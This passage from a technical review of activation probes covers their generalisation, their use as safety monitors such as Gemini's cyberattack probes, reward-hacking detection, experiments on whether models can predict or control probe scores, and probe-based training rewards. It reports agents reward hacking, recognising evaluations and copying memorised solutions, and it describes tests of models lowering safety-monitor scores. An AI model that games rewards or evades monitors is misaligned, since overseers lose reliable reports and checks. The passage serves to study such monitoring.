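| From the same collections as the training essays | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| From a collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

On new collections, the average probe was thus little better than three simple counts. Neither the non-linear probes nor larger models solved the problem. Among three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, the average agreement on new collections was 0.384 for the one with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.352 for the one with 8 billion.

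The essay collections differ in language level. Only 2 of the 806 Italian essays are above level B1, while all but one of the 488 essays in one English collection are at B1 or higher. A probe can therefore use an essay's language or set topic to narrow down its level, without measuring how well it is written. These patterns remain in the test set under a random split, but testing on a collection left out of training removes them, much as testing an image model's probe on a new visual style does.

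Some of the drop probably has other causes. The collections assign levels in different ways: one averages the marks of three raters, another converts rankings by 37 judges, and a third uses the level of the learner's course. Even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly would disagree with some of these labels. Kappa also tends to be lower when the test essays cover a narrow range of levels, as they do in several of the collections. The predictor based on text lengths lost 0.110 under the same conditions, which roughly indicates how much harder the new test is. The probes lost 0.208, and the additional loss is better evidence that they had learned features specific to the collections.

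## Probes as monitors of working models

Some developers run probes as monitors, which score a model's activations while it runs and raise an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. A good monitor catches most real cases and raises few false alarms on the inputs it receives in use. It can do this without detecting the property it is named for. Suppose that 95% of people who ask a chatbot for help with a cyberattack mention a software exploit, and 1% of other users do. A probe that detects only such mentions would catch 95% of the requests for help with attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe would stay useful as long as both groups kept writing this way, but its success would not show that the model represents attacks.

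Success in practice is stronger evidence of a stable correlation than a good score on held-out data. Real inputs vary more than a research dataset, so a probe that works on them probably does not depend on the quirks of one dataset, unlike the proficiency probes in the previous section. This success is not evidence that the network uses the information.

### Rare cases and false alarms

A probe's alarms are less reliable when real cases are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a probe flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms would be real.

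If half the requests were attacks, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. With one attack in 1,000 requests, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so it cannot be used to detect this problem. A monitor whose alarms are correct 9% of the time may be good enough if an alarm only triggers a second check, but not if an alarm blocks the user.

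### Comparing a probe with the text

A developer does not need a probe if counting words would raise the same alarms. The usual text-only baseline is therefore a logistic regression trained on the same labels as the probe, using word counts that give less weight to words found in most texts (TF-IDF).

Probes sometimes beat this baseline only slightly. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts detected sycophantic replies from Google's Gemma-3-12B with an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, and activation probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher. Lee and Kondor found that probes had a clear advantage over word counts for sentiment, 13 points out of 100, but only a modest one for some safety concepts.

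Testing whether a probe detects harm or only alarming words requires harmless prompts that contain the same words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Across four models, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text classifier's. On prompts from other sources, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

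A probe that outperforms word counts has access to more than vocabulary, but a better text classifier might do as well, since word counts ignore word order and most of what a sentence means. The baseline should also be given everything the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes with a text classifier for predicting a model's decision about whether to intervene. The probes were only modestly better before the model reasoned and substantially better afterwards. But the classifier was given only the prompt, while the later activations also reflected the model's written reasoning, which may state or strongly suggest the decision.

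### Reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for detecting this in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking actions. Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. The company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its examples include agents that recognised they were in an evaluation, reasoned about hidden tests, or copied a solution from memory when they had been told to work it out.

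Goodfire computed the probe as a difference of means from simple synthetic examples of code. None of its labels come from judgements about the agents' real runs, so applying the probe to those runs tests it under distribution shift. Goodfire reports that the probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught hacks that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed.

Catching hacks that readers of the text missed is a real advantage for a monitor. It shows that some information was easier to get from the activations than from the text, at least for those readers. The text may still have contained that information, and a stronger reader, or one trained on the same examples, might have found it. The high rate of hacking also makes accuracy a misleading measure of any such probe. On a benchmark where 96% of runs contain a hack, a monitor that flags every run is right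 96% of the time, so the useful figures are the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

Goodfire's title says that models "know" when they are reward hacking, though the post puts the word in quotation marks. This could mean only that a signal in the activations accompanies hacking, and a probe that works on new tasks is evidence for that. It could also mean, more strongly, that the model represents its own conduct as cheating.

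To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another describes a system for translating between aerial photographs and street maps that cheated by hiding information in its images. These examples are good evidence that the direction responds to cheating described in ordinary prose as well as to features of the synthetic code. But the model was only reading these texts, not hacking anything, so the direction may respond to the topic of gaming a test, whoever is doing it. In that case, an honest agent that thinks about hidden tests in order to avoid exploiting them might also trigger the monitor.

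To help determine whether a probe detects cheating or just discussion of grading, researchers could compare honest and dishonest runs in which the agent discusses the grading equally often. They could also compare hacks with honest work in runs that never mention grading. A probe that distinguished cheating from honest work in both comparisons would still meet only the first of Levinstein and Herrmann's conditions for representation, that the activations carry the information. Researchers could test whether the model also uses the information by changing only that signal and measuring whether the agent hacks less or describes its work differently. Showing that the signal can misrepresent would require cases in which it is active because the model mistakes honest work for cheating.

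The signal may also mean different things in different situations. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied agents in two simulated environments where they could game the reward. It concluded that a monitor needs information about the agent's context as well as activation scores. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* concludes that a probe may not be needed when a program can verify a hack from the output.

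### Predicting success before the answer

A monitor can also estimate whether a model is about to fail. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For mathematics, the label was whether the most common of the model's five answers was correct. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort. The last three columns are AUROCs averaged over three test sets.

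| Reasoning effort | Answers correct | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

As the model reasoned for longer, it answered more questions correctly, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones. At high reasoning effort, a small neural network regained most of the predictive performance the linear probe had lost. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the information is still present but has become less linearly separable.

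That may be part of the explanation, but the word-count baseline fell by 0.10 over the same range, compared with 0.14 for the linear probe. So success must also have become harder to predict from the question by any simple method. We would expect this if the remaining failures depend on mistakes in reasoning that the model has not yet written.

The recovery is also less certain than the table suggests. One of the three test sets, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions, and the model got 28 of them right at high effort, so a third of the average depends on how each probe ranked the two wrong answers. The non-linear probe did not help on other tasks. On programming problems at high effort, it scored 0.64 and the linear probe scored 0.69. For questions from a school mathematics competition, the label was the share of correct answers. The linear probe's rank correlation with that label fell from 0.58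 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, and the non-linear probe's fell from 0.44 to 0.11.

The questions a model fails tend to be ones that people find hard, so Lugoloobi and colleagues checked whether their probes detected more than human difficulty. They used the difficulty ratings in the competition data, which are based on students' results. Even at high effort, a linear probe predicted these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83, much better than probes predicted the model's own success rate. But at every level of effort, the probes trained on the model's success predicted its failures better than these ratings did, so they must have detected something more specific to the model than human difficulty.

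The predictions saved money even though they were far from perfect. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave each model in a pool its own probe and sent each question to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of the best single model at about 70% lower cost. The saving does not depend on whether any model uses the information to decide how to answer.

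### Probes for Gemini

Google has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind this. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests resemble ordinary security work and may be buried in very long prompts. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts only, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources.

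The table compares some of their probes with Gemini models that read and judge the prompt. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets. A false alarm on ordinary requests counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Weighted error |
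|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The standard linear probe scores every token and takes the average, so a short request in a long prompt barely changes the result. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 score 10 points higher than the rest, the average rises by only about 0.001. The second probe in the table uses the same weights but takes the highest value of a moving average. It missed hardly any long attacks, so the first probe failed because of the averaging, not because information was missing. But a long prompt gives a probe many chances to score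 a harmless passage highly, and the false alarms rose to 13.6%.

The third probe compares windows of ten tokens and learns how much weight to give each token in a window. It performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But this probe first passes activations through a small neural network, so its success is weaker evidence about linear structure than a linear probe's would be.

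If attacks were rare, most of this probe's alarms would be false. With one attack per 1,000 requests and only short prompts, about 12% of its alarms would be real, compared with 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe alone for clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

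### Single neurons as detectors

A probe trained on labels can pick up whatever happens to accompany them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written as part of Anthropic's programme for research fellows, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried detectors that need no training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose individual neurons in open models, based on the passages that activate each neuron most and its contribution to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

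The trained classifiers may do better because they combine information from many neurons, or because they also exploit features of the labelled collection. Testing them on data from another source would help distinguish these explanations, since only an advantage that comes from features of the collection should disappear. The neurons are also attractive as evidence because Shone and Dunlap could use them to steer the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

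These results also qualify the usual view that single neurons mix too many concepts to be interpreted. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output for two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

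### When to use a probe instead of a language model

A language model can judge text from a written instruction, without labelled examples or access to activations, and it can give reasons that a person can check. A probe's main advantage is that it needs less computation. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per number in the activation. That makes it practical to check every request, or every step of an agent's work.

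Labelled examples can also convey a distinction that is hard to put into an instruction. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, introduces nine tasks about models' written reasoning, such as predicting what a model will do next. On data unlike the training data, probes often did better than language models that had seen few or no examples. But so did classifiers that used only word counts, so the advantage may come from training on examples rather than from access to activations. The comparison is also limited to tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor did poorly, and no method was best on all of them.

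Developers may also prefer a probe when they can't rely on what a model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic is giving more attention to monitors that read activations because capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This makes reliable probes more valuable, but it doesn't show that existing ones are reliable. In Cooney's tests of models trained to lie, the only detector that still performed well was a language model that read the written reasoning.

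A probe is also tied to the model whose activations it was trained on, whereas a judge works on the output of any model. This matters less when the new model is derived from the old one. Tsatsos applied probes trained on four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027. The vector between the mean activations for safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but a probe can still work after such a rotation as long as the two groups remain on opposite sides of its boundary.

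## Language models that predict or control a probe's output

A probe that works well as a monitor could fail if the monitored model learned to predict and control the probe's output. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models can do this. They show a model the scores a probe gave to its activations on earlier sentences, then ask it to predict the next score or to raise or lower it. A model that succeeds may be using information about its own internal states. But it may only have learned which kinds of sentences score highly, which anyone could learn from the same examples.

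### Three things an imitator can learn

An imitator is any model or person that reproduces a probe's output. Suppose a truth probe ignores the word "not", so it labels "The city of Beijing is not in China" as true. An imitator of this probe might learn whether statements are true. It might instead learn the probe's particular errors from the text, for example by also ignoring "not". Or it might have access to the activation's position along the probed direction, which is the internal quantity the probe reads. Researchers can distinguish these three cases by looking at the probe's errors and by editing activations.

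| What the imitator has learned | Where the probe is wrong | If researchers edit the activation but not the text |
|---|---|---|
| The label | It disagrees with the probe | Its output stays the same |
| The probe's errors, from the text | It agrees with the probe | Its output stays the same |
| The internal quantity | It agrees with the probe | Its output changes with the probe's |

The overall rate of agreement with the probe is a poor guide to what an imitator has learned, and it only loosely limits how accurate the imitator is. Suppose that the label is yes or no, that the probe is right on a share a of the examples, and that the imitator agrees with the probe on a share b. The imitator is right when it agrees with a correct probe and also when it disagrees with a wrong one. If x is the share of examples where it agrees with a correct probe, then it agrees with a wrong probe on b − x and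 disagrees with a correct one on a − x. That leaves 1 − a − b + x where it disagrees with a wrong probe, so

accuracy = x + (1 − a − b + x) = 1 − a − b + 2x

The share x cannot be larger than a or b. It also cannot be smaller than a + b − 1, or the remaining share would be negative. Putting these limits into the formula gives

a + b − 1 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − b|

With a = 0.90 and b = 0.85, the imitator's accuracy can be from 0.75 to 0.95. Out of 1,000 examples, the probe gets 100 wrong and the imitator disagrees with it on 150. In the worst case, all 150 disagreements fall on examples that the probe got right, and the imitator is right on 750. In the best case, 100 of the disagreements correct all of the probe's errors and the other 50 introduce new ones, so the imitator is right on 950. If the disagreements are independent of the probe's errors, the imitator's accuracy is 0.78.

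An imitator that knew every label would agree with this probe on 90% of examples, but so could one that was right on only 80% of them. Reporting agreement separately for the examples the probe gets right and those it gets wrong is therefore more informative. Even high agreement on the probe's errors may not mean that the imitator is predicting the probe, because the same ambiguous sentence may mislead both.

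### Predicting labels made from activations

In neurofeedback, people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They used short first-person sentences describing moral and immoral acts. For each sentence, they averaged a model's activations over the tokens at one layer and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labeled sentences above the median 1 and the rest 0.

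Some of the directions came from a logistic regression trained to tell moral from immoral acts. Others were principal components, most of which had little or no overlap with the morality direction. In the reporting task, the prompt listed sentences with their labels, which it described as scores for the activation of "your brain". The model had to predict the label of a new sentence.

Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels more accurately as the number of examples grew. It learned the morality direction fastest and predicted it best. Among the principal components, it did better on those that explained more of the variance. Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can monitor directions in a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the activations. Logistic regression with full access to the activations predicted the labels derived from principal components much better than the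 model did, so the activations contained a lot of information that the model did not report.

The model could also do best on meaningful and high-variance directions just by finding patterns in the text of the sentences. If the labels closely follow morality, a few examples are enough to suggest the rule, and the model can apply it to the new sentence without monitoring its own activations. A high-variance direction may also separate sentences that differ in some obvious way, such as topic or length. Labels from a low-variance direction depend on small differences that may not match any simple rule about the text.

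Li, Xiong and colleagues also asked models to move their activations towards one of the two labels. In *explicit control*, the model wrote its own sentence. In *implicit control*, the researchers inserted a random sentence from the dataset as the model's reply, so the model could not choose the words. (Neither is related to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.) Explicit control worked best on the morality direction. Implicit control had a much smaller effect, close to zero in early layers. Both effects were generally larger in bigger models and deeper layers.

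Control was not very specific. For the first 32 or so principal components, prompts moved the target direction more than other directions on average, but for components 128 and 512 they did not. A prompt built for one of the early components was usually less effective at moving that component than prompts built for other directions. We would not expect this if the model were singling out the target direction and acting on it.

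### What a classifier can predict from the text

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested the text-based explanation. They shuffled the morality labels at random and trained the probe on them. The probe then defines a direction unrelated to morality, but each sentence still has a definite position along it. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters predicted the resulting labels little better than always guessing the more common label would.

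For the principal components, they trained a linear classifier on the average of a sentence's input embeddings, which are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. This classifier has no information about context or word order. Given the same number of examples, it predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. A model could therefore reach its score in the reporting task without access to its later activations.

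Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found the same problem in Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. That study used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for example by saying that Fiat made a car that Nissan made. The researchers measured how strongly each answer appeared in the model's activations, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from 30 examples. Llama 3 70B was 46% accurate for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A linear classifier given only the input embeddings for the names of the subject and the false answer reached 50% and 55%. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%, and the corresponding classifier scored 57% and 50%.

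This comparison is uneven because the classifier trained on about 450 examples. The classifier's result shows that the names alone are enough to predict the levels this well, but not that 30 examples would be enough to do so. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel suspect that both the levels and the predictions reflect something simple, such as how often a name appears in text.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also kept the text constant while inserting an activation that encoded the false answer, and the model's reports changed accordingly. This is better evidence, since no classifier of the text could have detected the edit. But if the model works out the level from its representation of the names, editing that representation will change the result. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses the edited information, but not that it monitors its own beliefs.

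### What failure on an arbitrary direction shows

Failure on the shuffled-label direction does not prove that a model has no access to its activations. One difficulty is that the prompts contained at most 499 labelled sentences, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, so even a classifier given the full activations might fit all the labels and still do badly on new sentences. A fairer test would be to train such a classifier on the same activations and shuffled-probe labels. If it also did little better than guessing, the model's failure would not be evidence that the model lacks access.

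Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel repeated the experiment on a Qwen model that accepts prompts long enough to hold more examples than there are dimensions. Its accuracy on the arbitrary direction was still low. This answers the objection that there were too few examples, but the model may have been unable to learn such a complicated rule from a prompt.

Access may also be limited to certain quantities. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, but they cannot report the combined activity of a random set of neurons. Similarly, a model might have access to its confidence in an answer but not to an arbitrary direction in its activations. The result with shuffled labels is evidence against a general ability to read out activations, and the result with input embeddings removes the main evidence for a narrower ability. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel likewise conclude only that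 the experiments do not establish access.

Li, Xiong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. They already concede part of the point in their original paper, where they do not claim any metacognitive ability beyond what ordinary learning from examples in a prompt reveals. They argue that an advantage of their method is that it specifies exactly which internal quantity the model should report, but this does not force the model to use that quantity. They also write in the published abstract that models can monitor "only a small subset" of their activations.

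### Holding the sentence fixed

Philosophers use *privileged access* to mean a way of knowing one's own mental states that no one else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a version for language models. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if an observer who knows only the model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably recover it, but the model can, because its internal states encode it.

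By this standard, neither kind of control in the earlier study is a good test. In explicit control, the model can get a high score from a morality probe by writing an obviously kind sentence. In implicit control, the model cannot choose the words, but it has seen the labelled examples and may have planned a kind sentence. Its activations could still reflect that plan while it processes the sentence the researchers inserted.

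Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples and fixed the sentence. They told a model to maximise a score while repeating one given sentence, without saying what the score measured. After each reply, for 50 turns, they ran a probe on the model's activations and returned a score from 0 to 100. In the first group of sessions, a higher score meant that the probe's output was closer to "positive". In the second group, it meant that the output was closer to "negative", and in the third the scores were random. A model that controlled its activations should end up with a higher probe output in the first group than in the second.

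They tested two Llama and two Qwen models at five layers each, with probes for the sentiment of film reviews, the morality of actions and the truth of statements. On film reviews at the middle layer, the probe's output rose over the session in all three groups, even when the feedback rewarded a lower output. Repeating a sentence many times must therefore be enough to move the activations along the probed direction.

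Aoki and colleagues compared the two rewarded groups on the last turn, using both the probe's output and the model's answer to a direct question, such as whether the sentence was positive or negative. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests. These included 24 of the 40 tests on film reviews but only 8 of the 40 on true and false statements. Split by model, they included 19 of the 30 tests on Qwen3-8B but only 6 of the 30 on the larger Qwen3-32B. All the effects were small, with the groups' average probe outputs differing by less than half a standard deviation.

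The tests could detect only changes in the rewarded direction. Of the 60 tests of the probe's output, 24 were significant. In at least ten others, the reported p-values are so close to 1 that the output must have moved clearly in the wrong direction. Feedback evidently affects the activations, but often not as instructed. Telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations did not help, and the number of significant results fell to 38.

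The probes were only 73.1% accurate on average, though they did better at the middle layers. This limits what the experiment can show about sentiment, morality and truth, because a model might raise the score without representing the sentence as more positive, or the reverse. Each probe was tested on only 20 sentences, so its accuracy is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points. The low accuracy matters less for the question of whether a model can control the score, since the score is an exact function of the activations whether or not the probe is right.

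Aoki and colleagues accept that a model could fail their test and still be able to control its activations. The task repeats one sentence, which produces few differences in activation for a model to learn from. People who learn to control single neurons usually practise for hours or days, which gives their brains time to change, whereas the models' weights stayed fixed throughout.

### Separating a good writer from self-control

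Aoki and colleagues did not establish whether models in the earlier experiments had succeeded by learning patterns in the text. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by having one model write sentences and computing the score from another model's activations. If a model can use access to its own activations to choose sentences, it should move its own score further than an equally skilled writer without that access can.

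The experiment used 42 measures of the activations, most of them chosen so that the score would be hard to guess from the text. On the scoring scale, 100 points covers nearly the whole range found in ordinary sentences. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models moved theirs by at most one point in either direction. But the two successful models moved other models' scores by similar amounts. No model did significantly better with its own activations than with another model's, so at least part of the success came from learning which sentences score well.

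Baldelli and colleagues then kept the sentence fixed, as Aoki and colleagues had done, and tested ten models over 30 turns. They compared instructions to raise the score with instructions to lower it, using sessions with random scores to correct for changes that happen anyway. Three models showed a small effect. The gap in score between the two instructions was largest for Qwen3.5-27B, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B had a gap of 1.1 points, and Gemma-4-31B had one of only 0.4. For the other seven models, the gap was no more than 0.2 points in either direction.

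Because the words were fixed, the models must have processed the same sentence differently depending on the scores they had seen. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores act differently under the two instructions, which could produce a small gap even if the models had no control over the probe's output. If the effect is real, it is about a tenth of the effect the best models achieved by choosing their words. In tests with probes trained as safety monitors, no model lowered the monitors' scores as instructed.

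### What successful imitation shows

If a classifier that has only the text predicts a probe's output as well as a language model does, the text contains enough information for the task. A developer might then be able to replace the probe with something that doesn't need access to activations. The result does not show how the language model makes its predictions, because it could still be using its internal states.

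A language model's ability to imitate a probe is not evidence that the probe detects the property it is labeled with, because a perfect imitator of a probe with 73.1% accuracy is also right 73.1% of the time. But if the model can predict the probe's errors from the text, those errors must follow a pattern, such as the probe ignoring "not". A researcher can look for that pattern and collect training data to correct it.

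Testing whether a model has self-knowledge requires comparing its reports with what an outsider could infer. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), define introspection as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than a third party could get it with the same amount of computation. They asked models to report their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The reports followed the style of the text, so a model that had written a "crazy" sentence tended to report a high temperature whatever the setting was. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

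Other experiments do find that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to describe which inputs activate its own features did so more accurately than other models trained on the same task, even more capable ones. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel object that a model already works in its own activation space, while another model first has to learn to translate from it. The advantage is real, but it may come from this difference in format rather than from self-monitoring. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than explanations by models from other families did, even when the other models were stronger and even for models that do no separate written reasoning.

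Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel regard a 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result. The researchers trained GPT-4o to choose between products, such as flats or refrigerators, according to random weights on five attributes. The weights never appeared in the training data. When the model was asked how much it valued each attribute, its answers correlated with the weights behind its choices at 0.54. The correlation was only 0.10 for a model without this training, so common sense about what people value does not explain the result. But an observer could estimate the same weights by watching enough choices. The model may also have stored facts about its preferences during training without monitoring its decisions as it makes them.

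Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that even privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own states as such. In experiments inspired by work at Anthropic, they added a concept's direction to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Llama-3.1-70B often reported one, but it also did so when the researchers had only written in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. They also tried offering "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. In one version of that test, the model correctly identified 40% of the real injections but called 38% of them prompt manipulations, so it may have detected only that something was unusual.

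A simple program could pass the original version of this test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector was unusually long. To find out whether a model does more than this, researchers would need to test it on unedited vectors that are unusually long and on edits that leave the length unchanged.

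## Probe scores as rewards in training

A developer can also train a model to score well on a probe. Unlike the monitors and experiments described earlier, this changes the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, each response earns a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make responses with above-average rewards more likely. This can take millions of rewards, which a probe can supply with little computation when checking each response properly would be too slow or expensive.

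### From grader to trained model

A grader that the developer trusts, such as a human expert or a large language model with web search, labels a sample of responses. The developer trains a probe to predict these labels from activations, then uses the probe's score as the reward for the *student*, the model in training.

Each step can add error. The grader is sometimes wrong, and the probe sometimes disagrees with the grader. The reward may leave out something the developer wants. As the student changes, it also writes responses unlike those in the probe's training data.

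Simple arithmetic separates the errors of the grader from those of the probe. Let p be the average score that the probe gives the student's responses, g the average score the grader would give them, and t their true average quality. If Δ is the change over training, then

Δt = Δp − Δ(p − g) − Δ(g − t)

Suppose training raises the probe's average score from 0.30 to 0.60, the grader's from 0.28 to 0.50, and true quality from 0.26 to 0.45. Of the 0.30 rise in the probe's score, 0.19 is real improvement, 0.08 comes from the probe overestimating the grader's score by more than before, and 0.03 comes from the grader overestimating true quality by more than before.

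A constant bias in the probe's scores does no harm, because it cancels out when training compares responses. But training can make the bias grow, because a response that the probe overrates gets as much reward as one that is better. Running the original grader on the student's responses shows how far the probe's scores differ from the grader's. Measuring the grader's errors requires something more reliable, such as human fact-checkers.

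### Training a model to correct itself

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used such a chain to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a model presents as fact. Their student was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, and their grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Gemma generated about 77,000 long answers to questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini extracted five million factual claims from these answers and classified 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, but could not classify the rest as either.

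Four probes were trained on Gemini's labels. One finds the words that make up each claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is wrong. If the estimate is at least 0.7, Gemma gets a new prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The last two probes score the retractions and corrections.

The probe that finds claims is a four-layer transformer, and the others are attention probes, like the best of Google's probes for detecting cyberattacks. Because none of these is a plain linear probe, their success is only weak evidence about linear structure.

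The reward for a correction is the probe's estimate of the probability that Gemini would accept it. The reward for a retraction is at most 0.65, because admitting an error is easier than correcting it. A copy of the original Gemma also checks whether each response is readable and specific, and responses that fail get no reward or a small penalty.

The reward also includes an adjustable deduction for retractions, meant to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at 60 to 40. This was needed because the student first learned to retract errors, which was an easier way to earn rewards than correcting them. After 60 training steps, it properly retracted 50% of the errors that the probes had caught, up from 13% before training, but corrected only 3%, down from 4%. When training ended after 360 steps, it properly retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

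### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the student on 999 new questions and used Gemini to grade the results. They kept the probes running during the test and used them to choose the best of 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim. Hallucinations fell by 58%. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
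| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Student alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Student with corrections and retractions placed in its text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after allowing for errors it resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from a change in what the student writes on its own. The 35 points come from placing each correction or retraction in the answer before the student continues. The student then makes fewer errors in the rest of the answer, perhaps because it no longer builds on a false claim or because it becomes more cautious. Much of this effect does not need training, since the original Gemma gained 24.9 points in the same way, according to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own post about the work.

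In answers with corrections, the share of claims that were wrong fell from 28% to 16%. These answers also contained 7% fewer claims, which could lower the number of errors without making the claims more accurate, but this explains little of the improvement.

The last 13 points depend on what happens to the 9.6 remaining errors. The probes caught 5.4 of them, and the student corrected or properly retracted 3.1. More than half of those 3.1 were retractions, which mark a claim as unreliable without giving the right answer.

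The probes also wrongly flagged an average of 0.9 true claims per answer, and the student retracted or changed all of them. The original Gemma had stood by 37% of the true claims that the probes flagged. The student changed because the reward for maintaining a flagged claim is zero, even if the claim is true. Prasad and colleagues count each lost true claim as a new error, so the 58% already includes these losses. They would matter more with a less precise probe.

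### Calibration, baselines and cost

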